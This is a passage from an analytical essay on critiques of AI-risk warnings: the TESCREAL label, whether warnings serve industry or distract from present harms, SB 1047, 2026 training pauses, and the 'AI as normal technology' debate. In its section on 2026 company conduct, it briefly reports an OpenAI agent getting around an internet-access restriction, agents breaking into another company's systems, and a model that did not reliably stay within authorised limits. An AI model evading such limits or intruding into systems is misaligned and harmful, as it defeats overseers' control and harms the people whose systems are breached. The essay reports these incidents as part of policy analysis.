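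Torres has replied that they never claimed everyone who identifies with one of the ideologies in the acronym is a TESCREAList. Effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare don't count, for example. Gebru and Torres likewise write in their paper that these ideologies drive the AGI race even though many people working on AGI don't subscribe to them. This answers Brennan's complaint about the paper, though perhaps not about everything Torres has written. It also partly answers Sennesh and Hughes, because movements can share founders and money while disagreeing bitterly, as Protestant churches do. But each exception Torres allows makes the label less informative about any particular person.

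Some people in these communities also consider the word an insult. A LessWrong post, *skeptical of the tescreal acronym read this*, includes the objection that an article about TESCREAL carefully cites sources for its history of the movements but not for its most serious accusations. It compares the label to a slur because critics apply it to people whether or not they accept it.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher who works on AI, objects that the account is "highly polemical" and ignores other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", which doesn't address the omissions. Globaia's own timeline suggests one omission. In 1955, two years before Huxley popularised transhumanism, McCarthy and his colleagues proposed to build machines capable of the most advanced human thought. Good had described the intelligence explosion by 1965, more than 20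 years before the Extropy Institute was founded. Gebru says other scholars have found eugenic undertones in McCarthy's generation too, but that is a weaker claim than the direct line of descent she and Torres claim for Goertzel's "transhuman AGI".

### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Galton, a eugenicist, introduced correlation and regression to statistics, and researchers who detest eugenics use both to measure racial bias in software. Likewise, the history of the TESCREAL movements can't show that superintelligence is impossible or that a misaligned superintelligence would be safe. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers think these ideologies undermine the moral and intellectual legitimacy of alignment research. If these critics mean that alignment researchers are therefore wrong about the technology,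 they are committing the genetic fallacy.

Gebru and Torres mostly avoid the fallacy of judging an idea by its origins. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they ask why people treat AGI as an unquestioned goal, and the goal's origin is a reasonable place to look for the answer. The strength of their claim that nobody can properly test an undefined system doesn't depend on the goal's link to Huxley.

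Origins also matter when people rely on a community's judgement instead of examining its reasons. Suppose ten well-known researchers each put the risk of catastrophe this century at about 20%. Their agreement is informative if they reached that figure independently, but if they read the same blog, attended the same conferences and took money from the same foundation, the ten estimates may be little more informative than one. Gebru and Torres's map of shared people and funders is useful for judging how independent such estimates are, and readers can use it without accepting their account of eugenics.

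Torres's own views show that someone can fear catastrophe while rejecting the movements that made that fear famous. Torres has left longtermism and rejects the posthuman utopia. But they have written that if advanced technologies keep developing at the current rate, a global catastrophe is almost certainly "a matter of when rather than if", and they support a moratorium on AI research.

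## Whether AI-risk warnings serve the industry and crowd out present harms

Torres warns of catastrophe as a critic of the AI companies, but many of the best-known warnings come from the people who run those companies. Critics say these warnings benefit the people who issue them, for instance by making a company look important and responsible. Critics also make the distraction claim, that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention and resources away from the harm AI is doing now, such as biased decisions about job applicants or the constant monitoring of warehouse workers.

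Either complaint could be true without the other. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from warnings about fire, even if nobody worries less about burglary as a result. A warning from someone with nothing to gain could still crowd other problems out of the newspapers. So we need separate evidence about why an executive spoke up and about whether the public has stopped caring about discrimination.

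### Warnings that make companies look indispensable

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that warnings about AI risk serve the industry and crowd out attention to present harms. He points out that Altman and Musk warn about AGI while racing to build it. In his view, the warnings turn them into "indispensable intermediaries between civilization and its potential destroyer", a role that requires enormous investment, little regulation and a small group of people making the decisions.

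The warnings can also justify going faster. Each company says that if it slows down, a less careful rival will get there first, so, as O'Sullivan puts it, "speed becomes safety". Inside the company, a team that publishes papers on preventing human extinction provides moral cover, because complaints about ordinary business practices look petty beside its work. Forecasts also help the companies, because a machine expected in five to 20 years is close enough to justify spending money today and far enough away that nobody has to answer for the forecast yet.

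O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI board's attempt to fire Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave unless he came back. Microsoft, which had invested billions, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity; it was about profit".

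The episode supports only part of his argument. It suggests that OpenAI put money ahead of its mission when the two conflicted. But the directors responsible for protecting the mission lost, and they should have had the advantage if talk of superintelligence were what gave people power at OpenAI.

The claim that the guardian's role requires little regulation is also doubtful. Anyone who believes that a product might kill everyone has an unusually good reason to regulate it, and Sanders and Casar have drawn that conclusion. O'Sullivan himself suggests that developers could have to show that a system is safe before they release it, which many of the people he criticises would welcome. He also calls the change of subject "neither accidental nor benign", which is a claim about intentions, but most of his evidence is about effects.

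Companies can also profit from playing the danger down. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the industry. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserve our full attention and was sceptical about futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023. Both men were making something close to the distraction claim, and new rules on advanced models might have affected both their companies. The argument that a financial interest counts against Altman's warning therefore applies to their reassurance too.

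### Forums, fellowships and prizes

Researchers and non-profit organisations outside the companies also benefit when people take the danger seriously, because their funding depends on it. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues studied how these groups built a field around the danger. The paper appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's.

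Ahmed and colleagues describe the people in AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They look at four activities that hold it together: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. As an illustration, they imagine a computer science student interested in the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. She takes a job building language models and spends her free time reading safety papers from the same forums. Eventually she realises that the community that shaped her main decisions is also shaping how companies, journalists and governments think about AI.

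Money made the community grow faster. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund gave grants to many organisations and individuals who spread the community's ideas. Interviewed in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed says that some of this money freed computer science professors from teaching for a semester. She says they treated it as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the ideas behind it. The fund dissolved after Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

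Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a successor to one of the fund's competitions, offering $225,000 for six winning entries that might change its views on when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, has a team whose job is to bring more talent into work on catastrophic risks, as a team member explains in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. A prize like this narrows research, because the funder chooses the question. But it also pays people to disagree with the funder, which suggests that the funder doesn't only want to hear its own opinions repeated.

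The study helps to explain how a belief can spread through jobs and friendships as well as arguments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on it to warn of a "monoculture" in which close-knit researchers rely on trust and reputation and stop checking one another's assumptions. The paper recommends that researchers publish their evidence in a form outsiders can challenge. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, add that the movement is a project of elites, unlike the mass movements for animal welfare or against climate change.

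Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, including AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether AI safety is unusually insular or only unusually well funded. Most academic fields recruit students, hold competitions and depend on grants. Work that benefits the field also doesn't always benefit AI companies. OpenAI gains when the field's recruits join it, but much less when a foundation pays a professor to find out how its models fail.

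### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. Warnings about AI could encourage capture by making company insiders the only experts officials consult. UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* gives an example from 2023, when President Biden told the heads of AI companies he hoped they could "enlighten us" about what was most necessary to protect society. The essay calls it undemocratic and absurd to ask the owners of a technology to solve a problem they helped to create.

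Strict rules can also suit the largest companies. If obeying a safety law cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $10 million in revenue would have to spend all of it. The large company might therefore ask for a law that its smaller rivals couldn't afford.

If this explained the warnings, we would expect the companies to support strict rules when a legislature proposed them. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. The following year California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that the federal government should make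 such rules. Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments that limited the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After Wiener accepted several of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Newsom vetoed it. According to Swoboda and colleagues, he said that it could burden the state's AI companies and that it overlooked smaller, specialised models, which might be just as dangerous.

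The bill exempted small developers, so it wouldn't have kept them out of the market. OpenAI's opposition therefore doesn't refute the theory that it wants rules to keep out competitors. A simpler and better explanation is that OpenAI liked the standing it gained from warning about AI but didn't want a state to impose binding obligations on it. It had also lobbied to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. Anthropic had more to lose by supporting the bill, which would have applied to it, but it gave its support only after the provisions it most disliked had been removed.

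### What the companies gave up in 2026

One way to test a warning is to look for conduct that a company interested only in profit would have avoided. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, shows little such conduct. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right".

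The promise carries some risk, since letting outsiders in could embarrass a company. But it doesn't slow development, and the proposals that would slow it depend on what competitors and governments decide. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down together could even protect their lead. But an executive who sincerely feared a race would also make his restraint conditional on his rivals', so the essay is weak evidence of motive. Anthropic had already dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in February 2026.

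The training pauses were more expensive. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, and its *Path to Astra* says it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after one of its agents got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

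A company that delays a major product loses sales and gives its competitors time to catch up. O'Sullivan had dismissed the industry's caution as "elaborate safety theatre", but OpenAI's pauses cost far more than a mere show of caution would need to. They may still have served OpenAI's interests, because its agents had already broken into another company's systems, and another such incident could bring lawsuits, frighten customers and provoke much stricter laws. Similarly, a carmaker that recalls a model with faulty brakes gives up money mainly to avoid losing more, and the recall shows only that it takes faulty brakes seriously. The pauses are better evidence that OpenAI worries about its current models than that it expects a superintelligence to destroy humanity.

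The accord signed at the White House on 29 September is the easiest of these acts to explain by self-interest. Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) agreed that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The companies gained a public display of responsibility without accepting any new legal duty, which largely fits O'Sullivan's argument.

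Some employees gave up more than their employers did. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company of "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. An essay in Prospect objects that journalists hardly asked what Coxon's claims were based on and assumed that people who make a technology must understand it best. That is a reasonable complaint, since giving up money shows that someone is sincere but not that he is right. Still, his resignation counts against the idea that such warnings are simply marketing. Swoboda and colleagues mention that in 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. This also counts against the marketing explanation, because a company that profited from every warning would have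 no reason to suppress them.

### Three experiments on public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested the distraction claim with 10,800 people. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part more than once, and the researchers balanced each sample for gender and political ideology.

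They divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short opening texts, about either AI as a threat to human existence, its immediate risks, or its benefits. The fourth read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in tone. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

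The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could have produced a difference of that size, allowing for the many hypotheses the researchers tested, 69 of which they had registered in advance. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
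| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
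| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Nearly all the ratings for immediate harm rose slightly or hardly changed, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from that harm. In the third study, participants in every group considered immediate harm more likely than existential harm.

The exception is the second study, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harm 0.42 points lower. The distraction claim predicts this result, which narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance. The third study didn't reproduce it, despite having more participants and asking each to rate every statement, rather than one of each kind as in the second study. The range of effects compatible with the third study, calculated from its published P value, runs from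 a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so it probably rules out a fall as large as the second study's, but not a small one. Hoes and Gilardi say in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more accurate than their title.

Participants also rated the impact of an existential catastrophe, on average, about the same as that of immediate harms such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hardly anyone would say on reflection that biased software is as bad as human extinction, so the question may not have measured quite what the researchers intended.

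The results also call for caution because a participant can rate both problems nine out of ten, whereas attention and money are limited. Asking people to divide a fixed budget between the problems would test the distraction claim more directly. Participants read only five headlines, and several years of news coverage could have a different effect.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. This suggests that warnings about extinction are a poor way to distract the general public, and that campaigners who want AI regulated may be wasting their efforts on them.

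### Money, news and legislation

Public concern could stay the same while institutions changed their priorities. If a parliamentary committee has time for only one AI bill this year and chooses one on models that might escape human control, job applicants will get no new protection from biased hiring software, even though voters may care about it as much as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It accepts Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential AI governance plans can create a "visibility gap" around harms that researchers have already documented.

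O'Sullivan thinks legislation has shifted towards extreme risks. Biden's 2023 executive order mentioned civil rights and labour, but he says it placed its most forceful obligations on developers of very large models. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce concentrated on extreme risks, while laws protecting workers from algorithmic surveillance became increasingly inadequate. Very senior politicians also spent time on existential risk from AI. *Big bang, low bar* notes that by late 2023 people were discussing it in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament.

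These examples show that governments paid attention to catastrophic risk, but not that this drew their attention away from other issues. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics has had "unusual success" in getting governments' attention, and that official documents on AI very commonly include large sections on ethics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate problems, though it didn't rule catastrophe out. The article itself argues that a focus on immediate harms doesn't adequately describe what AI could do to the global South either. It mentions the spread of misinformation in Kenya, which began before today's language models existed.

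The published evidence on funding is thin. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the *First Monday* issue, told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress, and asked how much room that leaves for other views. He gave no source for the figure. Even if it is right, the fellows may have added to the number of advisers in Congress rather than displaced those who worked on discrimination or labour.

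In 2023, Erich Grunewald made one of the few attempts to measure institutional distraction. According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, he found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms had grown or held steady as talk of existential risk increased, and that AI ethics organisations continued to receive funding. This counts against a large and sudden displacement. But ChatGPT had increased interest in every aspect of AI, so attention to present harms could have grown and still been lower than it would have been without the warnings. The figures also predate most of the events that critics now complain about.

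Distraction may be most plausible in news coverage, because editors choose whom to treat as an expert. Emily Bender, a linguist who has long criticised the industry, complains in Prospect that journalists believe AI insiders too readily, whether they are optimists or pessimists, and put critical voices in the "sceptics box". UMBAU compares Gebru with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who also left Google. Gebru lost her job there after criticising the company's products, and few people listened. Hinton left in 2023 to warn about AI, and major news organisations praised his courage. But the two cases differed in other ways, including Hinton's fame. Finding out whether the contrast reflects a general pattern would require counting articles and quoted experts over several years.

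### The distraction claim as an argument

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction claim formally so that they could examine each part.

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it leads companies to steer public debate towards future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on future systems in their legislative proposals.
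2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from that harm.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise almost eightfold between 2022 and 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives are prominent in policy discussions, but the tobacco and energy industries also dominated discussions of their own regulation, usually by minimising risks. Companies also respond to present harm when it damages their reputation. In February 2024, for example, Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, and the company's chief executive called the results unacceptable.

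They point out that Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed SB 1047. That example is weaker now, because in 2025 he signed a narrower law on the most advanced models. Still, his signing both kinds of law suggests that he isn't neglecting either problem.

Their main objection to the second premise is that attention isn't always zero-sum. A person who starts worrying about extinction may become interested in AI's other risks. Some safeguards also address both kinds of risk, since an independent auditor can look for discrimination as well as dangerous capabilities. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make a catastrophe more likely by aggravating other threats to humanity. If so, even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to address present harms.

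But Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the objection has limits. An engineer who spends a month removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent a future system from escaping control. They accept that such trade-offs could cause some distraction, but say no one has shown it to be significant. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so readers may want to check the paper's choice of examples.

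Neither O'Sullivan's examples nor a few examples of politicians and companies dealing with present harms can settle the distraction claim, because both sides need to estimate what would have happened without the warnings. One way to do this is to study sudden, widely reported warnings. Researchers could count articles about biased software, surveillance and working conditions before and after Coxon's resignation, and compare outlets that covered it heavily with outlets that barely mentioned it. A fall in these articles only in the first group would support the claim, while steady or increased numbers would count against it. The number of articles matters more than their share of AI coverage, which can fall simply because newspapers print more about AI.

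Researchers could look for displacement in funding by following individual foundations over several years. If a foundation cut its grants for work on discrimination while increasing its grants for work on extinction, that would be evidence of displacement, especially if its total budget stayed the same. Grants from new donors who had never funded work on discrimination would not be. In legislatures, researchers could record how much committee time each subject received and what happened to bills on surveillance or algorithmic management when they competed with a bill on catastrophic risk for the same slot. The results might differ between institutions, since a newspaper can publish an extra article more easily than a parliament can extend its session.

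## Which objections survive rapid progress in AI

Some objections to the superintelligence story are partly predictions about technology, so progress in AI can prove them wrong. The claim that AI can't do a lawyer's job, for example, will be false once a system does it. But critics could still object that nobody gave AI companies permission to replace lawyers, and more people would probably listen. This distinction matters because AI improved so quickly in 2026.

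### Objections that need AI to be weak

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, make the best-known case that the industry overrates its products. In *The AI Con* (2025) they argue that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies, and that language models merely extrude synthetic text, which readers then give meaning. They say that companies sell this text as a substitute for skilled work, and that managers use it as a reason to cut staff or make the remaining jobs worse. Bender and Hanna think that people who promise a machine utopia and people who warn of extinction both advertise a power that the machines don't have.

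Progress in AI weakens some of these objections more than others. Suppose a hospital replaces its interpreters with translation software that makes dangerous mistakes. If a later version makes fewer mistakes than the interpreters did, the safety objection no longer applies. But the interpreters have still lost their jobs without a say, and the developer may have trained the software on translators' work without paying for it. Bender and Hanna could keep those objections however good the software became. They would have more trouble maintaining that AI lacks the abilities claimed for it, at least in fields where independent tests show that it has them.

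An essay in Persuasion opposing a proposed treaty to ban superintelligence also relies on limits to the technology. Its writer says that self-improvement will level off, as nearly all real processes do, and that machines won't develop goals of their own. The writer compares programs that write programs to the move from assembly language to Fortran, after which people still decided what a program was for. That comparison becomes weaker as people delegate more of those decisions to AI. The writer also hopes that AI will help design a universal vaccine and protect us from asteroids, and anyone who expects AI to be that capable needs a good reason to dismiss its dangers.

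### Objections that hold at any level of capability

Will Fithian's reply to Wang's post is an objection about legitimacy, so it doesn't depend on AI being weak. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that a halt "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands", and he wants democratic government to set the agenda. A few executives would still be making decisions for everyone else if models stopped improving tomorrow, and those decisions will matter more if models keep improving.

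Objections about distribution also become more important as AI improves. Most people get their share of what the economy produces through wages. If machines could do nearly every job, that share would depend on who owned the machines and what governments taxed.

The objection about the choice of ends is slightly harder to assess. A superintelligent adviser could tell a town's residents exactly what a new road would do to traffic, incomes and wildlife, but they could still disagree about which of these matters most. If the adviser were also wiser than the residents about ethics, the objection would rest on the residents' right to choose for themselves, and no test of AI can settle whether they have that right.

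An article in New Humanist raises a different worry about democracy, that fear of superintelligence could lead governments to resort to emergency powers. The article calls for new laws to be open to challenge, limited in scope and reversible. The EU's AI Act does fairly well by that standard because elected bodies voted for it, but it has no firm expiry date that would force legislators to reconsider it. The British and American AI safety institutes were both set up without legislation. The warning applies whether or not superintelligence is coming, though how much it matters depends on how real the danger is.

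| Objection | What it assumes about AI | Effect of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI products can't do the work companies sell them for | They are unreliable | Weakens it, one task at a time |
| Promises and warnings both advertise a power that machines lack | The power doesn't exist | Weakens it |
| Self-improvement will level off | It will do so before AI becomes dangerous | Weakens it without refuting it |
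| Intelligence isn't a single quantity | Nothing | None, though a system can be dangerous without a ranking |
| AI will change society slowly | Organisations have to adopt it first | None, unless AI can act without waiting for them |
| Fear of AI may damage democratic lawmaking | Nothing, but its weight depends on the danger | Could strengthen the fear and the case for haste |
| Company leaders have no mandate | Nothing | Makes it more urgent |
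| The gains go to the owners | Nothing | Raises the sums at stake |
| Developers choose the ends for everyone | Nothing | Makes their choices more consequential |

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society slowly. They compare it to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" even though both transformed the world. Their argument doesn't depend on AI being weak, which makes it the most useful objection to test against rapid progress.

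Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that invention, application and adoption move at different speeds. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the paper, Narayanan gives programming as an example. Researchers invent language models, and companies turn them into products such as code editors. Some individuals then use these products to create simple apps, and society may eventually adapt to software that people tailor to themselves. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Institutions can take even longer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

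Narayanan and Kapoor separate capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to change the world around it. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have clouded people's reasoning. A crude program that runs an electricity grid has far more power than a brilliant model that can only answer a supervisor's questions. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who expect superintelligence assume more capable models will inevitably be more powerful, so they concentrate on not losing control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can use institutions, incentives and regulation to decide how much power AI gets.

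This is a good distinction, but companies have strong reasons to give AI agents power. An agent that waits for a person to approve every step saves less labour than one that doesn't. Limits on power therefore depend on somebody being willing to enforce them against the competitive pressure that critics of the industry complain about.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policy should build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists four kinds of resilience policy: protecting democratic institutions, developing the technical and legal capacity for defence, taking measures that would help however AI turns out, and taking those that assume people stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in a few hands, because they consider it infeasible and probably counterproductive.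 They don't oppose all regulation, and a legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that their argument doesn't extend to laws against existing harms such as deepfakes.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi (2026) raise a related objection in *AI as Social Technology*. They complain that writers on AGI treat it as a kind of alchemy that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, those institutions determine how fast anything happens.

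### The exchange with the authors of AI 2027

Two weeks before the essay appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon produce a superintelligence. Alexander replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Among other things, he disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and that people can control AI adequately without aligning it.

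Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 with a guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They say Alexander mostly talks past them, as their dispute about human limits shows. They had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that evolution on the savanna never selected humans for forecasting, so it would be odd if they had reached the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that human ability comes more from tools and training than from biology, and that forecasting is unlike chess, where huge amounts of computation give machines a decisive advantage.

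Newer evidence on persuasion favours Alexander. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The result doesn't quite refute the prediction, because donors may not regard giving to charity as acting against their own interests, but it makes the prediction look much less reliable.

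Alexander considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, a central point of disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor hardly discuss it, because they think obstacles outside an AI system will remain however well it redesigns itself. They say their framework would hold even if AI achieves self-improvement, but they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong in that case.

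Narayanan and Kapoor now say that "normal" doesn't mean predictable, and that in an ideal world their title would have been "AI as Technology". Few observers foresaw that chatbots would contribute to what people call "AI psychosis", for example, while widely predicted election manipulation didn't materialise. Narayanan and Kapoor say resilience should cover diffuse harms like these as well as catastrophes.

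In a joint statement in Asterisk, the two groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology until somebody built a strong form of AGI, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread soon. So Narayanan and Kapoor's view depends partly on no such system arriving and spreading soon.

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts half of Narayanan and Kapoor's case. He concludes that the labour market looks normal so far, but that the risks of AI don't and that they justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor's reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute), separates two arguments that readers had treated as one. Slow adoption explains why jobs change gradually, but it doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise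 a company before doing harm. Protection depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

They expect defenders to do well eventually, as they did with earlier tools for finding software flaws, but they don't expect a smooth transition. They say schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended. They argue that restricting models would help for a few months at most, since freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They therefore propose paying security experts to find flaws, testing the defences of public services, and screening orders for synthetic biological material more carefully.

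These proposals are sensible whatever one thinks of superintelligence. But they require competent government, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe the American federal government as sclerotic. A government that can't organise resilience might still be able to restrict a handful of companies. Even if restrictions gain only a few months, that time could be valuable to a hospital that hasn't finished repairing its systems.

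### Test scores and earnings in 2026

AI models made rapid progress on tests in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March, it reported a score of 0.50% for the best leading model. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. Astra also scored 99.9% that day with support software that included features designed by OpenAI, but the foundation uses the 62.7% score to compare Astra with other models.

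FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems collected by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when Epoch launched the test in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected faulty problems between the two dates, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't explain most of a rise that large.

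Businesses changed more slowly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that adoption among American firms had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. Similarly, MIT Sloan reported in September on a study of software development by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

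Capabilities rose steeply while other parts of the process held back the results, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The test scores are much stronger evidence against objections that depend on AI being unable to handle unfamiliar problems, but they don't show that a particular product does what its seller claims.

The 37% figure for earnings counts companies that report any effect, so it could stay flat while the effect at those companies grew. An increase of 13 percentage points in a year is quite fast for large organisations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, so some workers may already be feeling effects that national unemployment figures don't show.

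Kokotajlo and his co-authors can also reply that slow adoption by ordinary firms hardly matters to their scenario, which depends on adoption by AI companies. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. If that share keeps rising, AI could speed up its own development long before most accountants have changed how they work. But Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. In July, Kirgis and colleagues provided a more independent check in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The dispute between the two groups depends heavily on automated research, and outsiders can check little of the evidence about it.

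### Claims that superintelligence has arrived

On 22 November 2026, Musk wrote on X, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. Nobody has verified this claim. Wang claimed only that superintelligence was arriving, and he called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the product of an "alien mind that we don't understand".

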